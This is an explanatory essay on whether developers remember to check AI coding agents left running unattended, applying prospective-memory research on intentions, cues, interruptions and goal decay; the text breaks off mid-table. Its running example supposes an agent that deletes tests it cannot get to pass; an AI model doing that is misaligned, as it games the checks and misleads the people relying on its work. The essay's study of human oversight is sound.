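# Can people be relied on to check on AI agents they have left running?

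## What does leaving an agent running ask of a person's memory?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Software developers were the first to adopt agents, and people commonly give an agent a long job and do something else while it works. For example, a developer might ask an agent at ten in the morning to move a program's several hundred automated tests from an old framework to a new one. She watches the first few steps, sees nothing odd, decides to check again at half past ten, and leaves for a meeting.

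The work that the agent began at ten is a *run*, which lasts until the agent finishes or stops, or until someone stops it. At half past ten she plans to do a *check*, which means returning to a run, looking at what the agent has done, and deciding whether to let it go on. A glance at a progress bar is not a check if she would have let the run continue no matter what the agent had done.

A developer doesn't need to remember much about an agent that asks permission before every step. It halts until she answers, so if she forgets it, she mostly loses time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in agent sessions. *Auto-approve*, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each step, removes much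 of that wait. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made a setting of this kind the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, with an automated check that blocks actions it classes as risky. Under auto-approve, a forgotten run continues, and unless an alert reaches the developer, she comes back only if she remembers it.

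Agents work unattended for anything from a few seconds to a whole night. In August 2026 Anthropic described leaving its models running "for hours on large tasks", and gave the example of the self-driving company Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and return finished work. Runs that long were still rare at the start of the year. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand passed 45 minutes.

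Longer tasks still tend to need some human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours (an agent may take more or less time), and over half of those that the company's agents completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents were finishing, without intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, double the share in March. Someone had to find out whether each of the other 54% had failed or needed help.

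### Remembering without a prompt

Between ten and half past, the developer sees nothing related to the agent. To check it on time, she relies on *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something later, at the right moment, without being told to. *Remembrance of Things Future*, a research review by the NASA scientist Dismukes, attributes the difficulty to the missing prompt. When an examiner asks for the capital of Peru, the question prompts the student to search memory for the answer. The developer gets no such prompt at half past ten. She has to "remember to remember", as Dismukes puts it, by breaking off from her meeting and recalling that she meant to check the agent.

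The meeting is what psychologists call the *ongoing task*, whatever occupies a person between forming an intention and the moment to act on it. It takes up her attention, so in most situations the intention drops out of awareness and she needs a *cue* to bring it back. A cue is anything seen, heard or thought that returns an intention to mind. A colleague mentioning tests might be one. The agent's window on her laptop might have been another, but she left the laptop at her desk.

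The developer almost certainly still knows what she intended to do, even if she forgets to do it. In the standard laboratory experiment, as Dismukes describes it, people rate words on a screen for pleasantness and are also told to press a special key whenever one particular word, such as "dog", appears. They forget to press it on some trials, and sometimes on many. Yet when the experimenter questions them afterwards, they have little difficulty stating what they were to do and when. Similarly, if someone asked the developer at a quarter past eleven what she meant to do about the agent, she would answer at once. So a manager learns very little from hearing that everyone on a team knows they ought to check their runs, because they can still fail to think of it at the time.

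A *lapse* is a failure to act on an intention because it did not come to mind. Skilled and careful people have lapses too. The Association for Psychological Science's *When We Forget to Remember* opens with a surgical team that completes a difficult operation but leaves forceps inside the patient. It argues that such oversights may not reflect carelessness or lack of skill.

Psychologists disagree about what counts as prospective memory. According to Dismukes, Kvavilashvili and Ellis want to reserve the term for cases in which a person forms an explicit, one-off intention to do something later. That would apparently exclude most habitual tasks, interrupted tasks that nobody resumes, and failures to switch attention between two jobs in progress. Dismukes prefers to include them all, because people who fail in any of these ways think of themselves as having forgotten. The wider definition is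 more practical for agents. A person starting a first run probably tells herself when she will check on it. By the tenth run of the week, she may not tell herself anything and just expect to check because she always does. If she then fails to check, it would be odd to say that her memory played no part.

### The five steps of a check

Accounts of prospective memory usually divide it into three stages, which Dismukes calls encoding (forming the intention), retention (keeping it while doing other things) and retrieval (getting it back into awareness). These stages end when the developer remembers the agent. They would cover nearly all of a task like taking food out of an oven, but a developer checking on a run must also judge what she finds and, if the run continues, arrange to come back again.

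1. *Forming the intention.* At ten o'clock she settles what she will do and when. People can do this precisely or loosely, and the conditions they set, even if only implicitly, mark out a window in which to act. "Half past ten" makes a narrow window. "I'll keep an eye on it" makes one so wide that no particular moment belongs to it.

2. *Carrying it through other work.* The intention has to survive the meeting, including whatever the meeting turns into. She may not know at ten what she will be doing at half past, so she cannot easily picture the situation in which she will need to remember.

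3. *Recalling it at the right moment.* A thought of the agent at ten past ten comes too early, and she has to put it away and recall it again. At a quarter past eleven it may come too late.

4. *Inspecting the run.* She reads what the agent has done and compares it with what she asked for. This step depends on skill, time and attention more than on prospective memory, although she does need to recall what she wanted in the first place, and perhaps which of several runs she is looking at.

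5. *Setting the next check.* If she lets the run go on, she needs a new intention, and she has to form it just when she is keen to get back to the meeting.

Setting the next check is the easiest of the five to overlook. A four-hour run checked every half hour needs seven checks before it ends, and each of the first six has to end with a plan for the next. If she looks in at half past ten, finds everything in order and goes back to other work without planning to check again at eleven, she has stopped supervising that run without deciding to. Dismukes notes that people also sometimes forget whether they have recently done a recurring task, such as taking medication. Someone with three runs open could skip a check because she mistakenly believes she has just done it.

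### "Every half hour" and "when it pings"

Research on prospective memory distinguishes two kinds of intention. An *event-based intention* is an intention to act when something happens, such as giving a friend a message when you see her. A *time-based intention* is an intention to act at a set time or after an interval, such as taking food out of the oven in 20 minutes.

Someone who plans to check an agent every half hour has a time-based task. If she is in a meeting at half past ten, nothing in the room changes to remind her. A clock on the wall helps only if she thinks to look at it and remembers why the time matters. The task is event-based if the software alerts her instead, with a sound or a notice on her phone. She then has to connect the alert with what she meant to do.

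A study by Kvavilashvili and Fisher, which Dismukes summarises, set almost the same pair of tasks using a telephone. Some participants had to call the experimenters at a particular time seven days later. Others had to call when they received a certain text message, which also came after a week. All of them kept a diary of each time they thought of the call. Across three experiments, they thought of it about eight to eleven times on average during the week, or little more than once a day. Even that count may be too high, since keeping the diary could itself have reminded them. Often they thought of the call because they came across something related by chance, such as a telephone, a diary or a watch. A week is much longer than a meeting, so the numbers can't simply be scaled down to half an hour. But the general pattern does carry over, in that the intention was out of mind most of the time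 and came back occasionally, often by chance.

Time-based intentions also differ in how exact they are. Ellis distinguished a *pulse*, which a person must carry out at a specific time, from a *step*, which can happen anywhere in a broader period. The developer's "half past ten" sounds like a pulse, but she probably treats it as a step, and twenty to eleven would do. A cook can look up the cooking time in a recipe, but the developer cannot know how late she can safely check, because she cannot predict when the agent might misread an instruction and start deleting tests that it cannot get to pass.

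For many purposes, it makes sense to wait for a notification, but notifications mark only the events that the software can detect, such as the end of the run, a blocked action or a question from the agent. The agent's questions do help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but cautioned that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that has misunderstood the job and is proceeding smoothly gives no sign that anything is wrong. There may not even be a final notification. In August 2026 Wired reported, in a story relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent, Codex, would keep working until the user explicitly "put it to sleep". Such runs have no natural end, so a person who wants to check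 on one has to choose when to look.

An intention can also change from one kind to the other. If the developer sets a phone alarm for half past ten, or decides to look "as soon as the meeting ends", she makes a time-based intention event-based. An event-based intention can also become time-based. Suppose the agent pings at 10:20, while she is presenting. She sees the notice, thinks "in ten minutes", and carries on talking. The ping will not sound again, so she now has to remember to check at the right time, during a more demanding ongoing task than before.

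The wording of a notification also affects how much a person has to remember. Someone who sees only "Task finished" has to remember that she meant to read the changes before anyone used them. She has very little to remember if the notification is "Read the 14 changed files before merging."

### Three reasons a run goes unchecked

Suppose that by noon the agent has deleted forty tests and nobody has noticed. This could have happened in at least three ways. The developer may have forgotten to check at half past ten. She may have chosen not to look, either at half past ten, when she remembered but judged the meeting more important, or already at ten, because the agent had done such jobs well before. Or she may have opened the laptop, skimmed a page of green ticks and seen nothing wrong, without examining the deletions.

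Only forgetting is a lapse of memory, so an alarm at half past ten would have helped the developer if she forgot to check on the agent. It would have done almost nothing if she chose not to check, or if she checked and missed the problem. If she chose not to check, the question is whether her trust in the agent was justified. If she missed the problem, she needed a better view of the work or more time to review it.

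Choosing not to look can be a reasonable policy. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approve about twice as often as newer ones, yet also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. The company thinks they had switched from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needed correction. That is plausible for the turns they interrupted, when someone was evidently paying attention. For the other 91%, the data don't distinguish users who were watching and saw no need to step in from those who had decided to be elsewhere or had forgotten that the agent was running.

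Failing to notice a problem while checking is a separate weakness from forgetting to check, and it can be severe. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid professionals worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The sessions ran in a test environment rather than the testers' own projects, which may have made them less careful. But the result did not depend on prospective memory, because the prompt was on the screen and required an answer. So even if the developer remembered to check the run at half past ten, she could still miss a problem.

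A log of her activity would show whether she checked on the agent, but if she didn't, it wouldn't show whether she forgot or stayed away on purpose. Someone would have to ask her what she had intended, and even then the answer may be a mix of both. She might have remembered the agent at half past ten, chosen to give the meeting another ten minutes, and then forgotten about the agent until lunch.

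## How do people remember to act later when nothing prompts them?

Before 1990, psychologists had published only a few papers on prospective memory, most of which used one-off errands, such as asking a participant to remind the experimenter to make a telephone call at the end of the session. An errand gives only one success or failure per person, so comparing two conditions takes many participants. In 1990, Einstein and McDaniel published a task in which participants press a special key when a particular word appears. It yields many results from each participant, usually in less than an hour. Rummel and Kvavilashvili (2019), in *Take the Field!*, mention that some researchers call it the drosophila of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists rely on.

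### The laboratory task

The participant first learns an ongoing task demanding enough to occupy her. In 1990 this was a test of short-term memory. Later experimenters have often used *lexical decision*, in which she sees strings of letters on a screen and presses one key for a word and another for a non-word. The experimenter then tells her which word, the target, calls for the special key. Typically, five to ten minutes pass before the first target appears, and nobody reminds her of the instruction. The target appears several times, at intervals ranging from under a minute to several minutes, and the experimenter counts how often she presses the special key.

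The computer also times her answers on every trial without a target, when she only has to do the ongoing task. The longest argument in the field has been about those reaction times.

Unlike a laboratory participant, a developer who means to check an agent at half past ten sets her own intention and gets only one chance per check. The participant sees the target again a few minutes later. For reasons like these, Dismukes warns against applying laboratory results directly to work and daily life.

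### Does remembering always take attention?

Rebekah Smith, a psychologist at the University of Mississippi, argues that people can act on an intention only if they keep some attention in reserve for it. *Prospective Memory*, by Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, explains her theory with the example of a cyclist who wants to buy bread on the way home. While watching the traffic, the cyclist also has to stay prepared for a bakery to appear, or she will ride past it. Smith thinks some preparation is always necessary, though it may be faint and at the edge of the cyclist's attention, and a big red "bread sale" sign requires less of it than an ordinary shop front does.

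Smith tested this in 2003 by giving all participants a lexical decision task and half of them an intention to remember as well. Those with the intention answered more slowly, even on trials without a target. Psychologists call this slowing the *cost* of the intention, and Smith takes it as a sign that the task did not have the participants' full attention. *Loads and loads and loads* reports that people with higher costs also remembered the intention better, but that other experimenters have found no cost.

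Smith argues that people start preparing only when they reach a setting where the cue is likely, so they don't have to stay prepared for a bakery through a whole working day. She and two colleagues asked participants to remember to get money at a particular cash machine while they looked at photographs of their own campus and judged whether each one showed more than five people. Having to remember the cash machine slowed these judgments less when the photographs followed the order of a real walk than when they came in random order. On the walk, the slowing increased as the pictures got closer to the machine.

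McDaniel and Einstein proposed a rival account, the *multiprocess theory*, in 2000. They accept that people sometimes monitor for a cue, much as Smith describes, but argue that in other cases a good enough cue will bring back an intention the person has entirely forgotten about. A cue works better if it is closely tied to the intended action. People who must respond to the word "church" do much better when the response is "steeple" than when it is "sauce". A cue also works better if it stands out, like one word in capitals among others in lower case.

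In this theory, the most important factor is whether a cue is *focal*, meaning that the ongoing task already makes the person attend to the feature that defines the cue. In a 1993 experiment by Maylor, participants named famous people in photographs. Some also had to press a key for anyone called John, and others for any man with a pipe. Those watching for Johns did better, because the task already made them think about names but didn't require anyone to look for pipes. For someone deciding whether strings of letters are words, the word "tortoise" is a focal cue but the letter "t" is not. Across many experiments, focal cues also slow the ongoing task less than nonfocal ones do.

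Loft and Yeo used participants' speed on the trials just before a target appeared to judge whether they were monitoring for it. A participant who answered as fast as someone with no intention to remember had probably stopped monitoring. People forgot more often after such lapses when the cue and response were unrelated (seeing "mouth" and having to say "table"), but not when they were closely related ("mouth" and "wash"). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that remembering always requires attention in reserve, although Smith could reply that a small amount of preparation might not show up in reaction times.

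The two sides have since moved closer. In experiments with a single focal cue, some laboratories have found that holding an intention in mind measurably impairs performance on the ongoing task, while others have found no such effect. Supporters of the multiprocess theory now accept that even unaided recall is not fully automatic. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* summarises work by Harrison and colleagues in which a moderately demanding second task did not disrupt this recall, but generating random numbers did. Smith accepts that the amount of attention involved can vary a great deal with the setting.

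A third group has questioned what the slowing means. Heathcote, Loft and Remington fitted a mathematical model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up, and the person responds when it reaches a threshold. If an intention used up attention, evidence for the ongoing task should build up more slowly. They found that it built up at the same speed and that participants had raised the threshold. On this delay theory, people hold back their answers a little to give themselves time to notice a target, rather than dividing their attention. Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel then told some participants to answer cautiously and not to monitor, and this did not help them remember. Supporters of the delay theory replied that the odd instruction may have made the special key seem more important, which would make the comparison harder to interpret. Bayen and colleagues conclude that the debate is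 "not yet settled".

The question was still open in 2026. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, report a general consensus that monitoring takes attention, but they found mixed support for one model of how it works. In that model, which Guynn proposed in 2003, monitoring combines a general readiness, which lasts as long as a person is somewhere the cue might appear, with separate checks of likely candidates. While on campus, someone looking for a brown-haired friend would stay ready the whole time but check only people with brown hair. The results supported the model when Valdez and Bugg used tasks close to Guynn's own, but gave it little support when they used lexical decision. In August 2026, *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory* still introduced Smith's theory and the multiprocess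 theory as contrasting accounts.

The two theories lead to much the same prediction for the developer in her meeting. If Smith is right, she has to keep some of her attention off the meeting, possibly for hours, and nobody has shown that people can do this. If McDaniel and Einstein are right, she can remember without monitoring, but only if she comes across a good cue, which is unlikely in a discussion of next year's budget. Under either theory, a conspicuous alert that names the run would help.

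### Watching the clock

Most of these experiments used event-based intentions. With a time-based intention, a person has to keep track of the time, and in 1982 Harris and Wilkins studied how people do this. According to *Temporal dynamics* (Fakour Manavi, Loprinzi and Smith, 2026), participants watched a two-hour film and had to hold up a card at set times, 3 or 9 minutes apart. The clock was behind them, so the experimenters could see every time someone turned round to look at it.

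People looked more often as the moment approached. Harris and Wilkins described what they were doing as *test, wait, test, exit*. A person tests whether it is time to act. If it is too early, she waits and tests again, repeating this loop until a test falls in the right period. Then she acts and exits the loop. A developer working this way might look at the clock at 10:10, 10:22 and 10:28, then open her laptop at 10:30.

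Later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern. In *Neural Mechanisms of Time-Based Prospective Memory*, participants checked the clock an average of 4.2 times in the last minute before they had to act, and 2.7 times in all the earlier minutes combined. The timing of checks seems to matter more than their number. According to *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, people who have to respond every three minutes do better if they check the clock in the last few seconds before each response is due.

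Ceci and Bronfenbrenner gave a similar task to children in 1985. The children had to take cupcakes out of an oven or recharge batteries after 30 minutes, and they played a video game while they waited. They looked at the clock often in the first five minutes, less in the middle, and often again towards the end. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner thought the early looks helped the children set an internal clock against the real one, so that they could then play for a while without looking. A developer who starts a run and walks straight into a meeting has less chance to do this.

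Looking at the clock doesn't guarantee that a person will act. Harris and Wilkins found that participants sometimes missed the moment even though they had checked the time only seconds earlier, and McDaniel, Einstein and two colleagues found the same in 2003. This is a weak point in the test, wait, test, exit loop, because a person who looks five seconds early sees that it isn't time yet, goes back to the film, and has to remember again.

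People also check less when checking has a downside. In the experiment in *The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory*, participants had to respond every two minutes during a lexical decision task. Some lost money only for missed responses. Others also lost money for looking at the clock, and they looked less often and missed more responses. A developer in a meeting would probably also check her laptop less, because glancing at it may look rude.

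Harris and Wilkins acknowledged that their model was largely descriptive, and it does not explain what makes a person test whether it is time to act. When people have to raise a card every few minutes during a two-hour film, the task may never be far from their minds, but over a morning it certainly will be. About a third of their participants said that the film had reminded them, for instance with a shot of an airport clock. Yet when three other people watched the film and noted every reference to time, they could not agree on what counted as one. Perhaps only people who have something to remember to do notice such references.

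Wilkins suggested in 1979 that remembering depends on luck of this kind. A person's thoughts wander according to what she sees and does, and she remembers the intention if they happen to pass near it at about the right time. If they pass near it too early, they move on and may not come back.

### Badges and telephone calls

Researchers had to leave the laboratory to find out what brings an intention back to mind over hours or days. In 1997, Sellen, Louie and colleagues (*What brings intentions to mind?*) studied this in an office whose staff already wore electronic badges. Each badge had a button and recorded where the wearer pressed it. For one week, participants had to press the button three times whenever they entered a shared work area called the commons. In another week, they had to press it three times at a few set times of day. In both weeks, they also pressed it once whenever the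 task crossed their minds.

The single presses show when people thought of the task. On visits when people remembered it, these presses became more frequent as they approached the commons, especially in the last 30 seconds, and dropped off after they left. When they forgot, the presses did not increase beforehand but often did just after they had walked out, because being in the room had reminded them too late. People also thought of the task more in stairwells and corridors than at their desks.

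Participants thought about the set times more often than about the commons, but did worse at the set times. Dismukes suggests they may have known the time-based task was harder and tried to compensate by rehearsing it.

Kvavilashvili and Fisher's *Is Time-Based Prospective Remembering Mediated by Self-Initiated Rehearsals?* reports the three studies behind the week-long telephone task and its diaries. In the first, which had 39 usable participants, everyone chose a time to call. The experimenters told them not to write the appointment down or ask anyone to remind them, so the results reflect memory without aids. All 39 called, but only 59% called within ten minutes of the agreed time. Ten people were more than an hour late, including one who was eight hours late. Only 3 of the 16 late callers said they had remembered but been unable to ring.

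The third study compared time-based and event-based intentions. Nineteen students were to call at an agreed time in the evening, and 20 were to call when they received the text message, which came at about the same time of day. In the time-based group 53% called within ten minutes, against 80% in the event-based group. The groups differed even more in forgetting. Eight of the nine late callers in the time-based group had forgotten, whereas all four in the event-based group had been unable to read the message or call straight away. Yet the time-based group had thought of the call more often during the week, 9.4 times on average against 6.8. The groups were small, but the badge study supports the same conclusion.

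Most of the extra thoughts popped into mind for no reason participants could identify. Those with a set time recorded about twice as many thoughts of this kind (4.4 against 2.2). Deliberate planning ("what do I have to do today?") accounted for only 6% of their thoughts, and for 6% to 15% among time-based participants across all three studies. Kvavilashvili and Fisher conclude that people go through something like the test, wait, test, exit loop over a week, but don't start most of the tests deliberately. An intention stays slightly active in memory, so it comes to mind now and then, either by itself or through a chance reminder.

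In the first study, people who called on time had recorded nearly twice as many thoughts about the call as those who were late (10.2 against 5.5). The thoughts may have helped by refreshing the intention, or the thoughts and the punctuality may both reflect how much the call was on someone's mind to begin with. Even on the last day, only 30% of thoughts fell in the hour before the call, so most came too early to prompt it.

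### Longer waits

Fakour Manavi and colleagues combined 22 studies of time-based tasks and found, as one would expect, that people did better after shorter intervals. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.09), a medium-sized effect. They found signs that journals had published too few null results, but correcting for this did not change the estimate.

Results vary much more between individual studies than the average suggests. Nigro and colleagues asked children aged 7 to 11 to remind the experimenter to make a telephone call. When the delay was 5 minutes, 11 of 20 did so on time, but when it was 10 minutes, only one child did. Conte and McBride found no significant difference in students' performance between delays of 1, 3 and 6 minutes. Carlesimo and colleagues found better performance after 45 minutes than after 10, both in people with head injuries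 and in healthy people. When McBride and colleagues asked people to post a card after delays of 1 to 28 days, younger adults did steadily worse as the delay grew, but older adults' performance declined only at the longest delay. The studies are also hard to compare because a delay that counts as long in one may count as short in another.

An experiment by Kourtesis and colleagues is probably the closest match to supervising an agent's run. Adults shopped and cooked in virtual reality and had to remember to do certain things after 15 to 30 minutes or after 45 to 60. They did worse with the longer delays, whether or not the experimenters prompted those who had forgotten.

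For event-based intentions, the length of the wait may matter less. Nigro and Cicogna asked people to give a message to a second experimenter, and people remembered equally well after ten minutes, two days and two weeks. This makes sense if seeing the experimenter was mainly what reminded them, since that cue is as good after two weeks as after ten minutes. But people can still forget if they don't act as soon as they are reminded. When Einstein and colleagues made participants wait just 5 seconds after the cue had reminded them, they were slightly but reliably worse at carrying out the intention. Waiting 15 or 40 seconds made them no worse than that. So a developer who sees an alert and finishes her sentence before responding runs a small risk of forgetting it.

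### Does it help to say that a task is important?

A manager may tell people who forget to check their agents how much it matters, and in the laboratory this kind of instruction sometimes works. Kliegel and colleagues told participants that pressing the special key was more important than the ongoing task. The participants slowed down on lexical decisions, which suggests that they were monitoring more, but they remembered better only when the cue was non-focal.

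Kvavilashvili and Fisher tried a stronger incentive in their second telephone study, which had usable data from 70 people, about half young adults and half aged 62 to 82. They told some participants that they would throw away all their diary entries if they called more than ten minutes from the agreed time. They just asked the others to call within ten minutes of it. The threat made no reliable difference to how many people called on time or how often they thought of the call. Kvavilashvili and Fisher suspect that most people were already trying hard. Among those who received no threat, 59% of the young and 79% of the old rated their motivation at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first study, late callers had been about as motivated as punctual ones.

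These results suggest that stressing a task's importance helps when people were not trying very hard and monitoring improves performance. A developer who already cares about her tests is unlikely to gain much from being told that they matter.

### How often do people forget?

Prospective memory has no general failure rate. The rate depends on the task, whether there is a cue, and how late a response can be before the experimenter counts it as a miss.

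| Task | Counted as a miss | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Respond at a set time in a laboratory (*Neural Mechanisms of Time-Based Prospective Memory*) | More than 3 seconds off | 24% |
| The same task | More than 10 seconds off | 12% |
| Remind the experimenter after 5 minutes, ages 7 to 11 (Fakour Manavi and colleagues, on Nigro's study) | Not done at the set time | 45% |
| Telephone at an agreed time a week later (Kvavilashvili and Fisher, three studies) | More than 10 minutes late, or no call | 41%, 26% and 47% |
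| Telephone on receiving a text message (Kvavilashvili and Fisher) | More than 10 minutes late | 20%, none through forgetting |

How well people did in the telephone studies also depends on how strict the deadline is. Between a quarter and a half of the people with an agreed time missed it by more than ten minutes, but across all three studies only three people never called on the day. Remembering late is good enough for a call to an experimenter and may be good enough for an agent that is drafting a report, but not for one that has started deleting tests.

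It is harder to measure how often people carry out intentions they set themselves, because researchers have to rely on what participants report. In *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks*, Holbrook and Dismukes had eight people record their intentions for a week and found that the participants framed them quite differently from the way experimenters do. Rummel and Kvavilashvili note that in this study and a similar one, most intentions were time-based and event-based ones were remarkably rare. People seem to rely most on time-based intentions, even though they are worse at carrying them out than event-based ones.

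It is also hard to tell in advance who will forget. Unsworth, Brewer and Spillers gave people two event-based tasks in the laboratory, then had them keep a diary of their failures for a week. The laboratory scores did not correlate with the number of failures people recorded. This may be partly because people who completely forget an intention can't record the failure.

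## Why do absorption, interruption and habit make people miss a check?

Psychologists find it hard to predict who will forget to do something they intended to do, but they know a good deal about when people forget. Absorbing work, interruptions and habits all make forgetting more likely, and a developer with an agent running could meet all three in one morning. At half past ten she may be absorbed in an argument about next year's budget. A colleague may then interrupt her on the way back to her desk, and when she sits down she may open her email out of habit.

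### Absorbed in other work

People tend to forget more when the ongoing task is harder, but the effect depends on what makes it harder. Einstein, Smith and colleagues found in *Aging and prospective memory* that participants forgot more often when they had to monitor a series of digits on top of their other work. In experiments of this kind, monitoring usually means listening for two or three odd digits in a row. But Otani and colleagues found that having people say the word "the" over and over did not make them forget more.

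In 1998, Marsh and Hicks investigated the difference using a common model of *working memory*, the system that holds information briefly while a person uses it. The model has one store for speech, another for what things look like and where they are, and a *central executive* that oversees both and controls attention. Marsh and Hicks gave people a series of tasks, each chosen to burden mainly one of these parts. *Prospective Memory in Dynamic Environments* (Stone, Dismukes and Remington, 2001) reports that people forgot more as the load on the central executive grew, but that loading either store made no difference.

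If that holds outside the laboratory, the developer is less likely to miss a check while copying figures off a slide than while working out how to answer a hostile question. Dismukes reports that strong cues are an exception and tend to work even when a task places severe demands on the central executive.

By contrast, people seem to remember intentions more easily in undemanding moments. In Kvavilashvili and Fisher's telephone study, people were more likely to think of the call while doing something fairly automatic, much as the badge wearers remembered their task in corridors and stairwells. Dismukes suggests that when a task does not fill working memory, other goals may enter it by chance, or that people may have learned to use quiet moments to ask themselves what else they have to do. Either way, the developer has few such moments during a morning of back-to-back meetings.

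It is less clear that taking a break helps. Hicks, Marsh and Russell found that people remembered better if they had breaks during the wait before any target could appear, especially breaks with nothing to do. Finstad and colleagues found that breaks during the ongoing task, when a target might appear at any time, did harm. People may spread their attention differently in the two situations. A coffee at a quarter past ten might therefore help the developer, but we couldn't conclude that one at half past would too.

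Kvavilashvili's 1998 experiment comes closest to measuring absorption itself. Georgian participants read a story aloud and had to say "detective" wherever the text had "prefect". They did worse on the last ten occasions than on the first ten, although practice should have improved their performance. Dismukes thinks the plot had drawn them in, which is plausible, but tiredness or a fading memory of the instruction could produce the same decline, and absorption is hard to measure objectively. If the plot was responsible, a developer who leaves an agent running during a meeting becomes more likely to forget it as the meeting gets more interesting, and by then the agent has also had longer to go wrong.

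### How a goal loses out to newer ones

Absorption explains why the developer doesn't think of the agent during the meeting, but not why she fails to go back to it afterwards. Older theories implied that returning to a suspended goal is easy. They treated goals as a stack in which finishing the top one exposes the one beneath, so checking the agent should come next when the meeting ends.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people store goals in the same way as other memories, so goals fade and get in each other's way. In their model every goal has a level of *activation*, which measures how easily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what a person does. They calculate activation as

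m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, T is the time since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Activation rises each time she thinks of the goal and falls as it ages.

Suppose the developer concentrates for two seconds on the thought "check the agent at half past ten". The model assumes that someone concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind ten times a second, so n is 20. Suppose too that she then turns to other things and doesn't think of it again. With T in tenths of a second, her goal fades like this:

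| Time since she began forming the goal | T | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 1.50 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.69 |
| 40 seconds | 400 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | −1.01 |
| 30 minutes | 18,000 | −1.90 |

In the model, a person cannot retrieve a goal without help once its activation falls below zero. Her goal of checking the agent reaches that point after 40 seconds. At half past ten, it also has to compete with whatever she is doing in the meeting. A question she has just spent two seconds taking in has an activation of 1.50, compared with −1.90 for the goal of checking the agent.

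Concentrating harder on the goal at the start would help, but she would have to do so for more than 13 seconds to keep it above zero for half an hour. A goal that strong also lingers after she has dealt with it and interferes with later ones. Altmann and Trafton calculated that when a new goal comes up about every seven seconds, the best compromise is to spend one or two seconds on each. They based that figure on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle that takes a minute or two to solve. The half-hour figures here apply the formula well beyond those data, so they are better treated as an illustration than as a forecast.

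In the model, an old goal can return if a cue gives it extra activation (*priming*). But the cue must already be linked to the goal, and people make that link by having both in mind at once before they turn away. The agent's window would be a good cue for the developer because she was looking at it when she decided to check, but the clock in the meeting room would be a poor one unless she had pictured it at ten o'clock.

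This makes the last few seconds before an interruption important. Altmann and Trafton distinguish the alert, such as a ringing phone, from the interruption itself, such as the conversation that follows. They call the gap between them the *interruption lag* and predict that people who use it to link their goal to a cue will resume more easily. A developer has plenty of time to do this if she sees a calendar notice five minutes before her meeting, but almost none if a colleague appears at her desk already talking.

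The model also applies to mistakes made at the end of a job, such as driving away from a petrol station without replacing the cap. Byrne and Bovair proposed that the main goal, getting petrol, keeps the smaller step of replacing the cap active in memory, but only until the tank is full. Altmann and Trafton go further and conclude that people will forget the last step by default unless something, such as long practice, has linked it to the step before. Reviewing an agent's finished work could be a step of this kind. When the agent reports that it has moved the developer's tests to the new framework, her main goal appears complete before she has reviewed the work.

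Other psychologists have suggested that intentions have a special status that protects them from fading. In experiments that Goschke and Kuhl began in 1993, people memorised two short lists of actions, such as the steps in setting a table. Once told which list they would have to perform, they responded faster to words from that list than to words from the other one. Altmann and Trafton reply that participants could briefly rehearse the list they would need, and that in their model a second or two of rehearsal is enough to matter. Dismukes adds that researchers had looked for the advantage only over waits of up to 30 minutes, and had not shown that it helps anyone remember to act. The finding therefore offers the developer little reassurance about remembering a check.

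Altmann and Trafton built their model to explain how people solve puzzles, but *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) later fitted a version of it to data from Einstein and McDaniel's key-press task.

### Failing to go back at all

Most experiments on interruption measure *resumption lag*, the time between the end of an interruption and a person's first action on the original task. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles and found that they took longer to recover their goal after a longer suspension or a more complex interruption. People also need time to regain their speed after they resume. In an experiment by Altmann and Trafton (2007), responses became faster over roughly the first 15 seconds.

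Someone supervising an agent needs to know how often people never go back to an interrupted task, since a delay of a few seconds hardly matters. Most of these experiments cannot measure this because the task usually stays on the screen, which keeps participants from forgetting to resume it.

In *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, Dodhia and Dismukes (2009) designed an experiment in which people could forget to resume an interrupted task. They thought people fail to resume for three reasons. First, interruptions often come too abruptly for people to form a clear intention to return. Second, when an interruption ends, new demands arrive before people have time to think about what they left. Third, no distinct event, such as a bell or a word on a screen, marks the end of an interruption, so people have to work out that it is over and may move on to the next thing instead.

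Students answered 220 multiple-choice questions on a computer, in 20 blocks of 11, each on a single subject such as vocabulary or mathematics. Five times, two seconds after a question appeared, the background changed colour and a block on another subject replaced the question. The students knew that they should finish the new block and then press a key to return to the old one. If they didn't press it, the computer showed the message "Loading next section" for 2.5 seconds and went on to the next block. They could still go back during that block.

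In the first experiment, different groups of students did the task under different conditions. In the second, each student saw an "End of interruption" message after some interruptions and not after others.

| What the students saw | Interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|
| First experiment: nothing extra | 48% |
| A blank screen for 4 seconds before the interruption | 65% |
| A reminder to return, for 4 seconds before the interruption | 65% |
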